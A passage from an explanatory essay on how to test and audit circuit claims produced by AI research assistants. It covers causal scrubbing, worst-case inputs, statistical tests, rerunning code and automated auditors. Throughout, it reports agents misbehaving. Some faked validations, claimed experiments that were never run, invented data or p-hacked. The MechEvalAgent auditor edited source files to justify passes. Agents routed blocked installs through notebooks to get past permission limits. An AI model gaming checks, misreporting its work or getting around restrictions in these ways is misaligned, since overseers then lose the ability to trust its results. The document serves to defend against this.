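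Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If an explanation omits the Negative Name Movers, the adversary can add them and show that the score falls. In delegated research, a second assistant could act as the adversary.

Causal scrubbing tests the description of each part of a circuit as well as the list of parts, while faithfulness tests only the list. However, someone has to translate the explanation into a precise graph, and each result takes many partial runs of the model. Testing the full bracket explanation used up to 51 inputs for a single output.

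Few researchers took up the method. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field. He believes people avoided the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that some explanations of very small models had held up well.

### Swaps that should change the answer

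An interchange intervention patches in an activation from another input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis in one mathematical theory. In practice, causal scrubbing makes swaps that should preserve the behaviour, while interchange interventions usually make swaps that should change it.

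This difference matters when testing the direction of an effect. Suppose we take a head's output from a sentence whose answer is "Tom" and insert it into the sentence about John and Mary. The score for "Tom" should rise if the head raises the score of the name it reads, and fall if the head lowers it. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the names differ.

A wrong explanation can still score well on an average over random swaps. In the model that reads three digits, suppose an assistant claims that A's threshold is 5 when it is really 3. We copy A's activation from one random input into another and compare the model's output with the output the claim predicts. They differ only if the copied digit is 4 or 5 and the second digit of the receiving input is 3 or less, which happens 8% of the time. The false claim therefore scores 92%. A tester can refute it with one swap by copying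 A's activation from (4, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1), because the claim predicts "no" and the model outputs "yes".

Each swap takes only two runs of the model, but deciding what to test is harder. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual structure. Letting an assistant search for a place where the swaps succeed solves that problem, but the search may find a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described, or one of several algorithms that fit equally well. A person should therefore decide on the location and the predicted effects before choosing the test inputs.

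### The inputs where circuit and model differ most

Researchers can also search for the worst inputs without using the explanation. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for the published IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts into a million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs on every pair. They looked at the maximum and the highest percentiles as well as the mean.

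In the main experiment, any corrupted prompt could be paired with any clean one. In a milder version, the two had to match in everything the original tests had kept the same, such as the place and the object in an IOI sentence.

| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: worst | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: 99th percentile | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
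| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means that it gives it about 1 in 7,000. So an IOI circuit that looks tolerable on average can fail badly on particular sentences, even ordinary-looking ones. In one, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house, and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model continues with "Stephen", while the circuit assigns a much higher probability to "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched cases listed for IOI, the circuit predicted the repeated name, which is the mistake the mechanism is supposed to prevent.

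The results for unmatched pairs are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend them because the accepted explanation of IOI doesn't mention places or objects, so changing these shouldn't matter. That is a fair test of the explanation, but the inserted signals may have pushed the circuit towards a particular answer. In the worst case, its top answer was "them", which naturally continues the corrupted prompt, in which Daniel gives a drink after Samuel and Adam have gone to the garden. Similarly, seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, and the circuit often answered with "file", one of that prompt's arguments.

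They also noticed that many of the worst IOI sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and speculated that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Grouping all the prompts by object partly supported this. But four of the ten worst unmatched cases involve a basketball, and the dataset contains only eight objects. The pattern is worth investigating but doesn't yet explain the failures.

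The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, the circuit and the model had the same top answer. Most of the worst prompts resembled "from the year 1694 to 16", where few later years remain, so spreading probability over other years is penalized more.

Searching for inputs on which the circuit fails helps test whether its parts suffice and whether the claim holds on other inputs. Twenty independent prompts have an 82% chance of missing a failure that affects 1% of inputs. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 0.1% of inputs requires about 3,000 prompts. Running that many is practical for a small model, and a directed search could find rare failures with fewer.

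An assistant can also optimise against this test. Using the worst-case divergence to guide circuit discovery, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose, would probably produce more robust circuits, but the inputs used for discovery could no longer serve as an independent check. An assistant can also improve its worst case by adding edges, so the circuit's size has to be fixed first. If the assistant runs the search for worst-case inputs itself, it has a reason not to search thoroughly, because a weaker search makes its circuit look more faithful.

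### Null hypotheses and random circuits

A statistical test can show whether a result is surprising enough to count against a claim. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* defines five such tests. Each has a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers reject only if the data make it implausible.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | don't contradict it |
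| Independence | After removal of the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to the intact model's | don't contradict it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a randomly added one in over 90% of comparisons | don't contradict it for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit in under 90% of comparisons | contradict it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of comparisons | contradict it |

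To test minimality, the researchers measure how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the edges the path added, and record the change. They repeat this thousands of times to find the range of changes to expect from edges that don't belong in the circuit. The random circuits in the last two tests also consist of complete paths, added until the circuit reaches a chosen size, which makes them a fairer comparison than scattered random edges.

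Six circuits took the first three tests:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The planted circuits passed every test, which is reassuring. The failures on equivalence are less informative than they look, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model fails, while one with large errors passes if it scores above and below the model equally often.

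Because the circuits failed on minimality, the researchers could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

A circuit can also pass the first three tests because there is too little data to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a circuit scores higher than the model on only 30% of prompts, so it should fail the equivalence test. At the usual 5% significance level, it would pass about 85% of the time with ten prompts and about 10% of the time with 200. An assistant that chooses its own sample size could therefore get a circuit to pass by using fewer prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

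All four circuits found in trained models were clearly better than chance. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random 90% of the edges will almost certainly leave out some that the task needs. If a candidate circuit is the mechanism, random circuits should do as well only when they contain it. This is a better test, and the induction circuit came closer to the ideal result than the Docstring circuit did.

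Removing the IOI and Greater-Than circuits by corrupting them alone did more damage than corrupting the whole model. One possible reason is that a fully corrupted model scores the possible answers about equally, while the parts left after removing the circuit push the output towards a wrong answer. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and the researchers concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

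These results are from 2024, and later search methods have made the comparison with random circuits less useful. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports circuits 80% more faithful than random circuits up to 60% of the model's size. Like passing Khadka's specificity check, beating random circuits adds little credibility to an assistant's finding. But a circuit that fails to beat them can be rejected quickly, because the test needs only about 100 random circuits and no human judgement.

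### From one version of a task to another

A circuit for IOI should work on other sentences that pose the same problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. The versions differed in wording, difficulty or vocabulary. The researchers ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each version and kept 5% of the model's edges. They then scored each circuit on 200 test prompts from its own version and from others, using the normalised logit difference, where 1 matches the full model.

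The table gives scores for some IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Each row is a circuit, named after the version on which EAP-IG found it.

| Circuit found on | Right name first | Right name second | Both orders | Letters for names | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Right name second | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
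| Letters for names | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The circuit found on sentences with the right name first, like the running example, recovers only about half of the model's preference when the order changes. If it merely copied the first name, its score would probably be negative, so it seems to contain part of a more general mechanism. But it scores only 0.59 even on the kind of sentence it was found on, and the circuit found with the right name second does better on three-person sentences than the circuit found on those sentences. Some of the differences in score therefore reflect how good each circuit is rather than which mechanism the model uses.

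The clearest difference is between the version with ordinary names and the version with letters, as in "Person X and Person Y". The letter circuit falls 13 points short on ordinary names, and the ordinary-name circuit falls 27 points short on letters. The two circuits share only 30% of the edges that appear in either, compared with 58% for circuits from two halves of the same version. When Rai and colleagues ablated edges directly instead of estimating their effects, both circuits again did much worse on the other version.

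Across all tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs of versions. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. That threshold doesn't cover the variation from running the search on new examples, which can change a circuit a lot. A fairer threshold would come from pairs of circuits found on different halves of one version. Some of the seven cases were also close, including one with a shortfall of 5.9 points against a threshold of 5.3.

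One reply to a failed transfer is that the circuit is fine and the task was too broad. The model may handle the sentences grouped under the name "IOI" in different ways. Rai and colleagues take this view and argue that circuits should describe mechanisms rather than tasks.

The best evidence that a circuit can score high on faithfulness while combining separate mechanisms comes from deliberately mixing tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its edges came from the two separate circuits, so it seems to combine both mechanisms, which can't be seen from its faithfulness scores. With plain edge attribution patching (EAP), the effect didn't appear in every mixture.

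They therefore estimate which edges matter for each prompt and group prompts with similar patterns before searching for a circuit for each group. The grouping completely separated different tasks. It also largely separated the versions in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, although only four of those pairs produced circuits with clearly separate roles. On the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

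The reply about broad tasks is reasonable, but it can excuse any failure if the assistant narrows its claim afterwards. The assistant should therefore say which sentences its circuit covers before anyone tests the circuit on new ones. Testing on templates the assistant has already seen is not enough, because it can include them all in its search and get a combined circuit that passes on every one. In GPT-2 small, a combined circuit did 88% as well on IOI as a dedicated one when IOI made up only 30% of the mixture. Held-back templates make the test hard to optimise against, and using them requires little more than writing the sentences and running the model.

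### Predicting an intervention in advance

The hardest test for an assistant to prepare for is one it doesn't choose. After the assistant submits its circuit and explanation, someone else picks an ablation or edit, and the assistant predicts the result before anyone runs it.

For example, the tester might take the output of the S-Inhibition Heads from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and insert it into the running prompt, where Mary gives the drink. If the usual explanation of IOI is right, the Name Mover Heads will attend less to "John", and the model's preference should shift towards "Mary". If the circuit just copies the first name, the preference should not shift. The result would therefore count against at least one of these explanations.

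Failed predictions can be useful too, since one led Wang and colleagues to the backup heads.

Several tricks that work on the other tests fail here. The assistant can't adjust its circuit to an unknown intervention or keep trying set-ups until one gives a good result. A vague explanation doesn't help either, because it gives no basis for a prediction. The test can also check the claim about what each part does, if the tester intervenes on that part and specifies the direction of the effect.

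How strongly a correct prediction supports a circuit claim depends on which interventions the tester chooses. Most single edges in GPT-2 small have little effect on any one behaviour, so "nothing will change" is often right. If that answer is right 80% of the time, an assistant that always gives it has about an 80% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 predictions right. If the tester chooses cases where two plausible explanations disagree, so that guessing succeeds half the time, the chance falls to about 2%.

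Correct predictions may also come from something other than the explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Knowledge of the model's internals might help more with predicting the effects of ablations, but the result is still a good reason to include a control. A second predictor should get the same questions without the explanation, and the explanation should be credited only with the improvement over that predictor.

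An assistant with access to the model could also run likely interventions beforehand and memorise the results. Removing every pair of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers takes only 12,090 tests. To prevent this, the tester can give the written explanation to a separate person or agent who cannot run the model, and score that reader's predictions. This also checks whether the explanation is clear enough for others to use.

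Running the interventions takes little compute. The tests mainly require time from someone who understands the claim and the alternative explanations well enough to choose good interventions.

A circuit claim that passes every test can still be wrong. Two explanations may agree on every intervention the tester chose, as some of the algorithms in Méloux and colleagues' networks did. Twenty tests will usually miss a problem that affects one input in a hundred. Tests that use only the standard IOI sentences don't cover variations such as mentioning John a second time.

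## Rerunning and auditing the assistant's research

The tests so far assume that the assistant measured what its report describes. A faithfulness score of 0.95 is worthless if a bug stopped the code from ablating anything. Tan gives an example from an IOI study in which an agent's "validation" only checked that each reported component was on the list of components the agent had started with, and ran no experiment. Other agents claimed to have run ablation studies that were not in their code.

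### What an auditor needs

A human or AI auditor can catch such faults only by comparing the report with other material. Bai and colleagues therefore require research agents to submit their plan, code and data along with the report. Logs matter too, because the final code may include only the experiments the agent kept.

| Material | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Plan | The assistant changed its goal, or replaced a method that gave poor results |
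| Code | An ablation does nothing, a formula is wrong, or a reported experiment doesn't exist |
| Data | The assistant used a subset, made up data, or tested on the prompts it had searched on |
| Logs | The report omits failed runs or other set-ups |
| Report | The conclusion contradicts the assistant's own numbers |

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much the extra material helps. They used projects from two AI systems that carry out machine-learning studies from idea to finished paper. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault, and asked a language model to identify the faulty ones.

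| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of a metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection of the runs with the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. Even with all the material, the model wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If only one project in five had a fault, about 60% of the model's warnings would be false. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults by hand, and natural ones may be harder to spot.

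Reading the code is not enough either. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) gave 22 language models scientific papers with their code and asked where the two differed. The best models found only 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies. Models had the most trouble when the code did something that the paper left out, because the text contained no clue about what to look for. An assistant that scores only its first 20 prompts without reporting it creates a discrepancy of this kind.

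### An auditor that runs the code

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an auditor based on Claude Code that runs the experiments as well as reading about them. They tested it on 30 research outputs in three groups of ten:

- In the replication group, an agent tested a hypothesis from published work. The tasks included IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronyms.
- In the open-ended group, an agent investigated a question with no known answer, such as how a model recognises that a question is unanswerable.
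- The third group consisted of code that human researchers had published with their papers.

MechEvalAgent works through a checklist of pass-or-fail questions on three topics. *Coherence* covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the report justifies its choices and gives error bars. For research done by agents, it also covers whether the agent did the task it was given.

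*Reproducibility* covers whether each block of code runs and computes what it should. The same model then repeats the study in a fresh session without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent checks whether the new numbers are within 5% of the old ones and support the same conclusions.

*Generalisability* covers whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and at least one new piece of data. Any new method the study proposes must also work on a similar task.

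The researchers ran each audit three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed in all three runs. Three researchers also completed the same checklists by hand, with one person reviewing each output.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the human experts | over 80% |
| Agreement without access to the code, or without running it | about 45% |
| Failures found by humans that MechEvalAgent also found | 67 of 87 |
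| Further failures that only MechEvalAgent found | 51 |
| Projects with at least one reproducibility failure | over 90% |
| Projects with at least one coherence failure | 80% |

The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it seems because about three quarters of all checks passed. If the humans passed a similar share, an auditor that passed everything would agree with them about 75% of the time. The 67 shared failures are better evidence, since such an auditor would have found none of them. The restricted versions were poor judges because they marked too many checks as failed, so their low figure doesn't necessarily mean they overlooked faults.

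One check behind the reproducibility figure fails if any block of code crashes, even if the agent fixed the error in the next block, and another fails if code is redundant. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nine findings in ten were false. The coherence figure could also come entirely from the check for error bars or other measures of uncertainty, which 80% of projects failed and none of the 20 agent-made outputs passed. It is more worrying that 23% of projects departed from their plan and 23% failed to justify their choices or conclusions.

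The generalisability checks were too easy. MechEvalAgent could try up to three new models or datasets, and one working example was enough to pass. With three independent attempts, a finding that holds on only 30% of models would pass 66% of the time. All the generalisability failures were in the human-written group, so the checks did not separate good agent-made findings from bad ones.

### The acronym circuit

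In one audit, MechEvalAgent repeated an agent's study of how a model completes acronyms. The agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's. MechEvalAgent found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72. The agent's code had scored only the first 20 examples, which its report did not mention, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. All three audit runs caught the difference, but the human reviewer missed it.

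The full dataset gave a better result, so the agent had not chosen a subset that inflated the result. The difference may also be noise, because a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85 if each example contributed one pair of values. The circuit could be good, but the audit showed that the report described a different measurement from the one the agent made. Another undisclosed subset might inflate the result.

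In other cases the score was valid, but the agent ignored it. An agent that replicated the IOI study concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit recovered −4.2% of the model's logit difference. In the study of unanswerable questions, ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Both numbers were grounds for rejecting the circuits, so reviewers should read the scores in the code's output instead of relying on the agent's summary.

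Human reviewers also made mistakes. One criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification, but the code switched models only because the first one failed to load. But another reviewer caught an error that MechEvalAgent missed, in which an average effect of +0.13 came from a single translation task.

### Who audits the auditor

Nobody knows how many faults the 30 outputs contain. The human judges co-wrote the study and had an interest in its success, and each output had only one judge. Their ratings of MechEvalAgent's assessments averaged above 4.7 out of 5 but covered only one of the three runs. The ratings also can't reveal faults that both MechEvalAgent and the judge missed.

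The overlap between the two sets of findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures both the humans and MechEvalAgent missed. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the failures that humans found. If it found the same share of all failures, its total of 118 implies about 153 in all, 15 of which are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for people to see are often hard for models to see too. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because the per-project averages in the appendix add up to about 137.

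In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. After Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and monitored changes through version control, it still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. They also report that it tended to avoid negative verdicts.

Such restrictions need to apply outside the agent's own tools. Goodfire saw agents that were denied permission to install software from the command line run the same command through a notebook, a file that combines code, results and text. MechEvalAgent also runs its code in notebooks. Giving the auditor a disposable copy of the project would protect the original whatever the agent does.

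Requiring all three runs to pass offsets some of the leniency by catching occasional slips, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes every time. The three runs gave identical verdicts more than 90% of the time on most checks, so the rule rarely changes the outcome.

Tan admits that his group does not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. One option is to insert known faults into sound projects and count how many the auditor finds, but this can make the auditor look better than it is. Baumgärtner and Gurevych had GPT-5 write artificial discrepancies, and GPT-5 then found 70% of them, but no model found more than 46.7% of the real ones.

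### Reproducible but badly designed research

Goodfire's researchers, who use agents for interpretability every day, describe three common faults:

- *Shortcutting.* An agent that could not download a dataset made up data and plotted the trend it expected to see.
- *P-hacking*, or making weak results look strong. Agents emphasised the one input in 100 that gave a positive result.
- *"Eureka"-ing.* Agents mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for example by accepting an accuracy of 100% at face value.

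Auditing the code and logs can catch all three. Goodfire keeps each experiment in a dated notebook with a descriptive name, and has a second agent criticise the work during or after the experiment. It also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication.

These measures don't detect a badly chosen experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one on language model personas and one on detecting changes in tabular data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

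The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the logs. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

The reviewers objected to hand-picked traits, small artificial datasets and sweeping conclusions, so a rerun would have found little wrong. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. A circuit study in which every test sentence puts the right name first would have the same problem, and a rerun would not reveal it.

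The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the same weaknesses but listed the worst ones among minor complaints. The agents added caveats but kept the same approach. Because both papers were poor, we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

This is a small study, and its graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions reproduced most of the failures, so those failures were not specific to one model.

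### How independent the auditor is

MechEvalAgent repeats each study with the same model that did the original work. If Claude can largely recall a circuit, such as IOI, the two sessions might agree only because both draw on the same paper. MechEvalAgent looks for signs of outside knowledge, but Claude's output doesn't always show that it recognises a task.

Models can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes model judges that marked wrong answers as correct because they would have given the same answers. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider.

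Another problem is that model judges may prefer familiar work. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to text from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that share a family with the model they score, in panels where no judge scores its own output. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements confused this preference with real differences in quality, since a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Shared mistakes are probably a greater danger for auditors that run code, because a preference for Claude's style won't change a computed score from 0.72 to 0.66, but two Claude sessions may misread the same ablation function.

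Auditing with a model from another company helps to some extent. Goodfire reports that GPT-5 spotted an error in experiment code by Claude Sonnet 4. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across companies and even across two kinds of AI judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated what such correlations cost. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

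n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. If three runs of one auditor had a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth only 1.15 independent runs.

These studies concern judges of written answers, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for auditors that rerun circuit experiments. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for finding the mistakes that judges share. Studies of planted circuits could serve as those examples if some contained deliberate errors.

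### Rerunning the code or writing it again

Using a different model helps little if it only reruns the original code, because a bug will produce the same wrong number every time. In the acronym case, rerunning the code would have scored the same 20 examples and returned 0.66. MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy because it worked from the written instructions.

| Fault | Rerun of the same code | New code from the written description |
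|---|---|---|
| The report misstates the code's output | Found | Found if the difference is large |
| The result depends on a lucky random seed | Found if the seed changes | Usually found |
| The code uses an undisclosed subset | Missed | Usually found |
| The ablation code does nothing | Missed | Found, unless the new code has the same bug |
| All test sentences share a pattern | Missed | Missed |

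A quick control also catches ablation code that does nothing. With Khadka's faithfulness score, an empty circuit should score 0 and the complete graph should score 1. If the ablation has no effect, the empty circuit will match the model perfectly, revealing the bug before anyone rewrites the experiment.

New code can also give a different result when neither version has a bug. The IOI circuit, for example, scores far higher when researchers ablate edges instead of heads. Someone who reimplements the test from a report that doesn't specify this choice could wrongly conclude that the original number was false. A fixed tolerance of 5% can lead to the same mistake, because a score from 20 prompts can move by more than that with different prompts. Running the original experiment on several samples of prompts would show how much variation to expect.

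### Fixing the analysis before the search

If the assistant can choose among 20 set-ups after seeing the results, most of its accepted circuits may be wrong. The simplest remedy is to set the prompts, metric, ablation type and passing threshold before the search starts. The assistant can still explore other set-ups as long as it reports them separately.

Luo and colleagues' experiments show why the final test results should stay hidden during the search. They gave the two AI research systems sets of five studies and asked which study to carry forward. They then reversed the test results, so that the study with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. After the reversal, one system chose that study 49% of the time, up from 0%, and the other chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

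An assistant can choose a metric arbitrarily even when the choice isn't self-serving. One of the systems was given two equally suitable measures of accuracy. With one measure listed first in the prompt, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but with the order reversed it reported both in 17 of 20. Fixing the metric in advance prevents both the effect of prompt order and any deliberate selection.

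Checking the assistant's code against its plan gives little protection if the assistant can rewrite the plan. MechEvalAgent compares the code with the final version of the plan, so an assistant that changes its plan after seeing the results can still pass. The auditor needs a copy of the plan dated before the first experiment.

Instructions alone may not hold the assistant to the plan. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the Claude agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them, although the GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result. It is safer for someone else to keep the test prompts and run the scoring code on the circuit the assistant submits.

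### What human review costs

Human reviews took 2.2 hours on average, with 1.0 hour for replications, 2.3 hours for open-ended studies and 3.35 hours for human-written projects. MechEvalAgent usually finished reviewing agent-made work in under 30 minutes and human-written projects in about an hour.

People can therefore check only a sample. If reviewers examine 30 randomly chosen accepted findings, which takes about 66 hours, and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of all accepted findings have one. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 reviews that find no serious fault, or about 660 hours.

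These figures assume that reviewers notice every fault. The reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study found 63% of the failures on the combined list (87 of 138). At that rate, the 10% limit requires about 46 clean reviews and 100 hours.

Reviewers can save time by letting an automated auditor rerun the experiments while they focus on whether each experiment could have answered its question. The failures that only humans found in Bai and colleagues' study were mostly about interpretation and scope. Bai and colleagues also suggest looking more closely at projects where the three audit runs disagree. That is a sensible use of extra hours, but reviewers still need to check the random sample as well, because the runs won't disagree about a mistake that the auditor makes every time.

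## Combining checks and deciding which findings to accept

Every check described so far misses some wrong findings, so reviewers have to combine several. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the checks miss the same ones.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose 30% of an assistant's findings are right, and a check passes 90% of right findings and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 findings, 270 right ones and 140 wrong ones pass. A finding that passes therefore has about a 66% chance (270/410) of being right.

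If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, 243 right findings and 28 wrong ones pass both, and the probability that a passing finding is right rises to about 90%. If the second check always repeats the first one's verdict, the same 410 findings pass and the probability stays at 66%. The gain from a second check depends on how many wrong findings it rejects among those that passed the first.

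A failure changes the odds more than a pass does here. A pass multiplies the odds that the finding is right by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), while a failure divides them by 8 (0.8/0.1). A finding that passes one independent check and fails another is 19% likely to be right, which is lower than before testing. Requiring findings to pass six independent checks of this quality would reject 47% of the right ones.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* showed that scores computed from the same runs share errors and are far from independent. KL alone picked the better of two circuits about 66% of the time, among circuits that search methods found in pretrained models. This excludes pairs of equal quality. When KL and the logit difference agreed, they were right 75% of the time, and when the probability difference also agreed, 79%. If the scores had been independent and equally accurate, these figures would have been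 80% and 88%. Some of the shortfall comes from pooling easy and hard tasks, but a reviewer's queue would contain the same mixture.

The 30% starting figure also has to be estimated. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it, and predicts that real evaluations will mix the two. Here, evaluating the process provides the starting figure, for instance through a random sample of the assistant's earlier findings that people reviewed in full. If only 10% of those were right, two independent passes would give 69% instead of 90%. A sample of easy findings would therefore make reviewers overconfident about hard ones.

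### CircuitKIT's six checks

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that runs six checks with one command. Causal patching and ablation use the same normalised score as Hanna and colleagues, and generalisation can use it too. Seth and colleagues call this score F. It is 0 for the fully corrupted model and 1 for the intact one. They write y_circuit for the circuit's raw score, usually a logit difference, with everything outside the circuit replaced.

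| Check | What it measures | What it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | F with the excluded edges set to their values on the corrupted prompt | The formula for F |
| Ablation | F with the excluded components set to zero or an average | The formula for F |
| Stability | How similar the circuits are when the search uses different samples of prompts | The search method |
| Robustness | How the patching score changes with reworded prompts or other corrupted prompts | The patching score |
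| Baselines | The circuit's score against equally large subgraphs, chosen at random or by the size of their weights | y_circuit |
| Generalisation | The score on a related task divided by the score on the original | y_circuit, or F in the normalised version |

An optional seventh check repeats the search and measures how consistently edits based on the circuit succeed. Seth and colleagues have not yet reported results for it.

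Two checks can use the same formula and still differ. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and counted how many of 15 heads from the published circuit ranked in each method's top 15 components. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP, IBCircuit trains a mask, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part.

| Search method | Patching | Ablation (zero) | Published heads in the top 15 |
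|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

The method that found the most published heads did badly on ablation, while CD-T, which found none, did best. Seth and colleagues take this as a reason to report several measures. Missing the published heads doesn't prove that CD-T's circuit is wrong, since 12 of its top 15 components are MLP layers, which the published circuit leaves out. The scored circuits are also much larger than 15 components, because CircuitKIT removes only 30% of a model's components at the setting used here. CD-T's circuit could therefore contain many of the published heads further down its ranking.

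Large circuits look more stable than they are because they overlap partly by chance. Across six models and two tasks, circuits from different samples of prompts had an average overlap of 0.80 to 0.92, but two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54.

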